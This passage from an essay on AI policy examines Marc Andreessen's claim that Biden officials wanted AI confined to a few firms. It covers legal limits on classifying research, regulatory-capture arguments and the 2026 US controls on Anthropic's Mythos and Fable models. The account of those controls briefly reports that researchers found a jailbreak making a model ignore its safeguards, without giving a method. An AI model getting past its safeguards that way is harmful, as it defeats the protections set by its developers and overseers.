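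Mark and Scher infer from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI, because engineers write, discuss and teach them. They think it probably does not protect weights, because nobody reads them and they serve as instructions to a machine. Opponents of regulation can reply that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so the model is hard to separate from the expression it produces. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either argument. If Mark and Scher are right, officials could more easily restrict the release of a powerful model than ban a paper on linear algebra.

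### What a secrecy law for AI would face

Congress could pass an atomic energy act for AI. Such a law would be unusual, since Quist describes the two Atomic Energy Acts as the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. It would also have to be explicit, because the Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims authority over a question of great economic or political importance.

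The harder obstacle is the rule against prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice Byron White noted that Congress had not authorised such a ban, which left open whether a statute might have changed the result.

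The government relied on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, when it sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. Government lawyers argued that facts that were harmless separately could become Restricted Data when a writer combined them. Judge Robert Warren admitted that the article was probably not a "do-it-yourself" guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner, and he banned publication. A newspaper then printed much the same information. The government dropped the case before a higher court could decide whether the born-secret doctrine was constitutional, and the magazine published the article.

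Under an AI secrecy law, the government would probably have a weaker case than it had in 1979. Everyone knew then what a hydrogen bomb could do, but with AI the government would have to convince a judge that a particular piece of research would directly cause a catastrophe. Mark and Scher consider this the main legal obstacle to classifying AI research, and they wrote in September 2025 that no AI system had yet demonstrated such destruction. A paper showing how to make a model design a working biological weapon might meet the test, but a general improvement in training efficiency would be much harder to suppress.

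Some advocates still want legal controls on AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit some AI research as well as very large training runs. It cites the Atomic Energy Acts, the Invention Secrecy Act and the *Progressive* case as precedents, and gives the transformer as an example of how quickly a new idea can advance the field. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the born-secret doctrine and patent secrecy among precedents for researchers to investigate. People who favour these controls are still looking for a legal basis, which suggests that Biden's officials did not have one ready in 2024.

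Andreessen had already discussed the comparison in March 2024, two months before the meetings. Fortune (2024) reported that he posted a thought experiment that treated AI like atomic technology in 1943, then called every part of it absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the comparison seriously. That June, in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness, he retold the story of Szilard's secrecy campaign to argue that AI companies should guard their methods and weights from China.

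Horowitz's milder version, that the government could classify the mathematics, is plausible as a loose reference to what happened in the 1940s, and it is legally sound for AI work under government control. Andreessen's conditional wording to Ross Douthat could even have meant asking Congress for a new law. In his July version, officials threatened to classify any troublesome area of mathematics, which they had no power to do. They would have needed a new statute that survived a First Amendment challenge in court, and even then they could not have made the attention formula secret, because it was already public.

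## How the claim is used in arguments against AI regulation

Opponents of AI regulation cite Andreessen's account in support of a broader argument. Few of them set it out in full, but it has four steps:

1. Biden officials wanted only a few AI companies, under government control.
2. Safety rules were their means of getting there.
3. Such control would do more harm than the risks it addresses, because it would shut out startups, let governments censor AI and help China take the lead.
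4. People should therefore oppose the rules and distrust those who propose them.

### An argument older than the meetings

Andreessen held most of these views before he went to Washington. Andreessen (2023) published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, eleven months before the meetings. It drew on the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that two groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the legal shops closed. Andreessen applied this idea to Prohibition and then to AI. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were the heads of AI companies, who would profit if regulation kept out startups and open-source software. He also called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. The headline of Gordon (2023), *‘Don’t let the thought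 police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, came from the essay's warning about censorship.

Andreessen was blunter on an a16z-sponsored podcast the following month. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023), he said these companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the business without "fleets of lawyers". He gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, saying that lobbyists had helped write it and that it had left the largest banks as dominant as before. An a16z spokesperson would not say which AI companies he meant.

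He also said on that podcast that policymakers in Washington were trying to figure out how to ban open-source AI, which meant telling people "they can't write code and put it on the internet". Eighteen months later, he told Ross Douthat that White House officials had told him almost exactly this. The officials may have confirmed a fear he already had, but he may also have remembered their position in his own earlier words. That possibility is another reason not to treat his quotations as a transcript.

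The Little Tech Agenda came out two months after the meetings and well before Andreessen told Rogan about them. In it, Andreessen and Horowitz described regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the established firms it is meant to restrain, and said it had produced "government-enforced monopolies and cartels" in one market after another. They promised to back or oppose politicians of either party on this issue alone.

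The story Andreessen later told Rogan differs from the 2023 theory, in which companies that want a cartel persuade the government to build it. He attributes the plan to officials and does not say that any company asked for it. Both accounts could be true, but people who cite the Rogan story as proof of regulatory capture are assuming lobbying that he did not describe.

### Rules that favour large firms without a plan

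Part of the argument holds even if no official said what Andreessen reports, because many regulatory costs are about the same for small and large companies. Suppose that testing, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year for any company that trains its own models. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.025 per cent. Regulation could have this effect whether officials wanted a cartel or cared only about safety.

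David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI until the spring of 2026, has made this version of the argument. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that on the *All-In* podcast in March he conceded that Anthropic might favour regulation for ideological reasons rather than to block competitors. He still called it regulatory capture, because it would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This uses the term loosely, since it normally implies that the industry shaped the rules on purpose, but his point about moats does not depend on anyone's motive.

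Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. Biden's executive order did this in effect, because almost no startup could afford to reach its threshold. SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Fortune (2024) reported that Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, still considered it the worst of that year's many AI proposals because it made developers liable for harm. An exemption also does little for a startup that builds on another company's open-weight model. If the threat of lawsuits led Meta to stop publishing its weights, a startup that relied on them would lose its model even though the law didn't apply to it.

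Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shared some of Casado's worries about hasty lawmaking. She counted 120 federal proposals on AI in a year and another 600 in the states. But she concluded that governments needed better evidence about the risks, more openness from developers and closer monitoring of models after release. Such measures would burden a startup, but much less than a licence that took a year to obtain.

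### What the story would prove if it were true

Even if Andreessen's account were accurate in every detail, it would show only what some White House officials wanted in May 2024. It would not show that the California legislators behind SB 1047 wanted the same thing, or that every safety rule serves to restrict AI to a few firms. A licensing system could do that, but a duty to report accidents could not, so each rule needs its own assessment. Yandle's theory explains why a rule attracts allies, but not whether the rule is justified, just as the harm alcohol does is unrelated to who profits from a ban.

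If a financial interest discredits the companies that ask for regulation, it should also discredit the investors who oppose it. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026), a critic of Andreessen's firm, writes that it helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on elections, and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws.

Of the three harms in the argument's third step, censorship is probably the most persuasive. A government that must approve a model before its release can demand changes to what the model says about politics. This danger exists whichever party holds office. Platformer reported in May 2026 that critics of the Trump administration's plans for reviewing models feared it would block those it considered "woke". The point about China is less clear. Delays to American models could help Chinese developers,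 but so could the theft of an American company's model weights, which some safety rules require companies to protect.

Whether control would be worse than the risks depends on how large the risks are, which is where the two sides disagree most. In the July 2024 podcast, as Techdirt quotes it, Horowitz compared precautionary rules to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. The comparison works if the first accidents are small enough to learn from, so people who think a single AI failure could kill millions reject it. Some readers who worry about such risks also believed Andreessen's story, and it could even reassure them that senior officials took the danger seriously.

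### From the 2024 campaign to Anthropic

Andreessen made the few-firms claim to Rogan three weeks after the 2024 election, too late to affect it. In July, he and Horowitz had warned voters more generally that Biden's regulators would crush startups, and had described a three-hour dinner with Trump at his New Jersey golf club. They read out the promise in Trump's platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI, and Andreessen said they had "confirmed" it with Trump in person.

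The day after the Rogan episode, the X account Geiger Capital posted a short clip of it. In the caption, which Power Line reproduced, the account accused Biden of "government regulatory capture" and likened the plan to the methods of the Chinese Communist Party. The exchange that the post quotes, about endorsing Trump, contains neither the accusation nor the comparison.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supports some regulation, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in it.

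On 1 March 2026, Sacks connected this charge to Andreessen's story. He endorsed the clip of Andreessen on Weiss's podcast and added that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to work at Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without certain restrictions, and Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using them two days earlier. Sacks's post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America, which went further than Sacks and wrote that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the plan.

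Anthropic did recruit former Biden officials. Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, joined the company in 2025, and Ben Buchanan became an adviser to it. But nobody has shown that any of the three attended the May 2024 meetings. Buchanan says he met Andreessen once, so he may have been a participant, but this does not connect him to the alleged remarks. Another Biden official, Anne Neuberger, joined Andreessen's firm, a16z, so a former official's new employer is weak evidence of what that official said in 2024.

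Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, reposted Andreessen's claim in June 2026. That month, the Trump administration forced two of the most capable AI models off the market.

### The Trump administration's own restrictions

The change had begun in the spring with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The White House asked the company not to widen access from about 50 organisations to 120. The White House had no specific legal power to enforce the request, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A few weeks later, the White House issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios'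 *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved organisations and Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered everywhere outside the United States and foreigners inside it, including some Anthropic employees. The company could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it cut everyone off. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say that the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

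Officials worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found one, and the company alerted the government. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) also reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without one. Independent security experts made a similar point in an open letter. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fearmongering eight months earlier, complained that it had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

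Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. The Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency rejected the first fixes and asked for more. The models returned on 1 July, after 20 days. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, and was still holding daily technical talks about its release. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) described American AI policy as "still a mess".

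Few startups could have managed what Anthropic did in those three weeks, and one with a single product and no one in Washington might well have gone bankrupt. Improvised government control may therefore favour large firms even more than written rules do. The episode also showed how one company's report could take another's product off the market. In *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026), a collection of reactions, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried about a system in which AI companies tested one another's models before the government allowed their release. Ball called the controls "simply cartoonish" in the same collection.

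### Whether Trump's supporters were inconsistent

In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), Techdirt editor Mike Masnick accused the investors who had backed Trump of hypocrisy. He argued that Biden's order had never come close to banning a model, whereas Trump had just removed two. He wrote that some of these investors were cheering and others were "conspicuously quiet". But *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

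Andreessen's own position is unclear, and no direct statement from him for or against the June controls has surfaced. He appeared on Rogan's podcast again in May, before the controls, and a16z's summary, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), lists censorship and centralised power among the subjects discussed. Around the time of the controls he posted a long satire on X that mocked both supporters and opponents of AI regulation, and Coinlive reported that it came to no single conclusion. At the end of June he told CSIS that regulation was among the main barriers to progress in AI. In July a16z's *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) reissued a 2025 podcast on which he and Horowitz had discussed AI policy with Sacks.

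Andreessen's firm, a16z, had already published one argument for government authority over AI. In *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay on the firm's website, Torenberg (2026) largely took the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic. He argued that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, a private company should not decide how the armed forces use it, just as J. Robert Oppenheimer should not have decided whether to drop the atomic bomb. Torenberg was writing about military use, so he did not directly contradict Andreessen. But accepting the comparison with the bomb makes it harder to object to the government also having a say in who builds AI, and Andreessen had dismissed that comparison in March 2024.

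The June controls were arguably quite different from the plan Andreessen described. They applied to two named models, followed a specific security complaint and ended within three weeks. They did not limit the number of AI companies, and they hurt a market leader, whereas the alleged plan would have protected the leaders from competition. Someone who objects mainly to a government-backed cartel could tolerate the controls without contradiction.

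That defence is weaker for people who objected to government control as such, as Andreessen did. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* quotes him as warning of "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists". Biden's order required developers to send reports, while Trump's officials took products off the market without a new law or a public hearing. Whatever the wording of the executive order, Ball's phrase about licensing describes the result fairly well if companies now expect to need official approval before releasing a model.

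### The argument after June

By October the White House was again urging the industry to police itself. Investors and founders at a San Francisco technology festival were delighted, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Sacks had also returned to his earlier theme in August, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune responded with a headline saying that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

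In November Amodei proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing for the leading developers, and letting the government block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. That charge fits the waiting period poorly, because a wait would slow the leaders, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. It fits the power to block training better, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would need permission from officials who had already dealt with Anthropic for years, and would have much less money to spend on persuading them.
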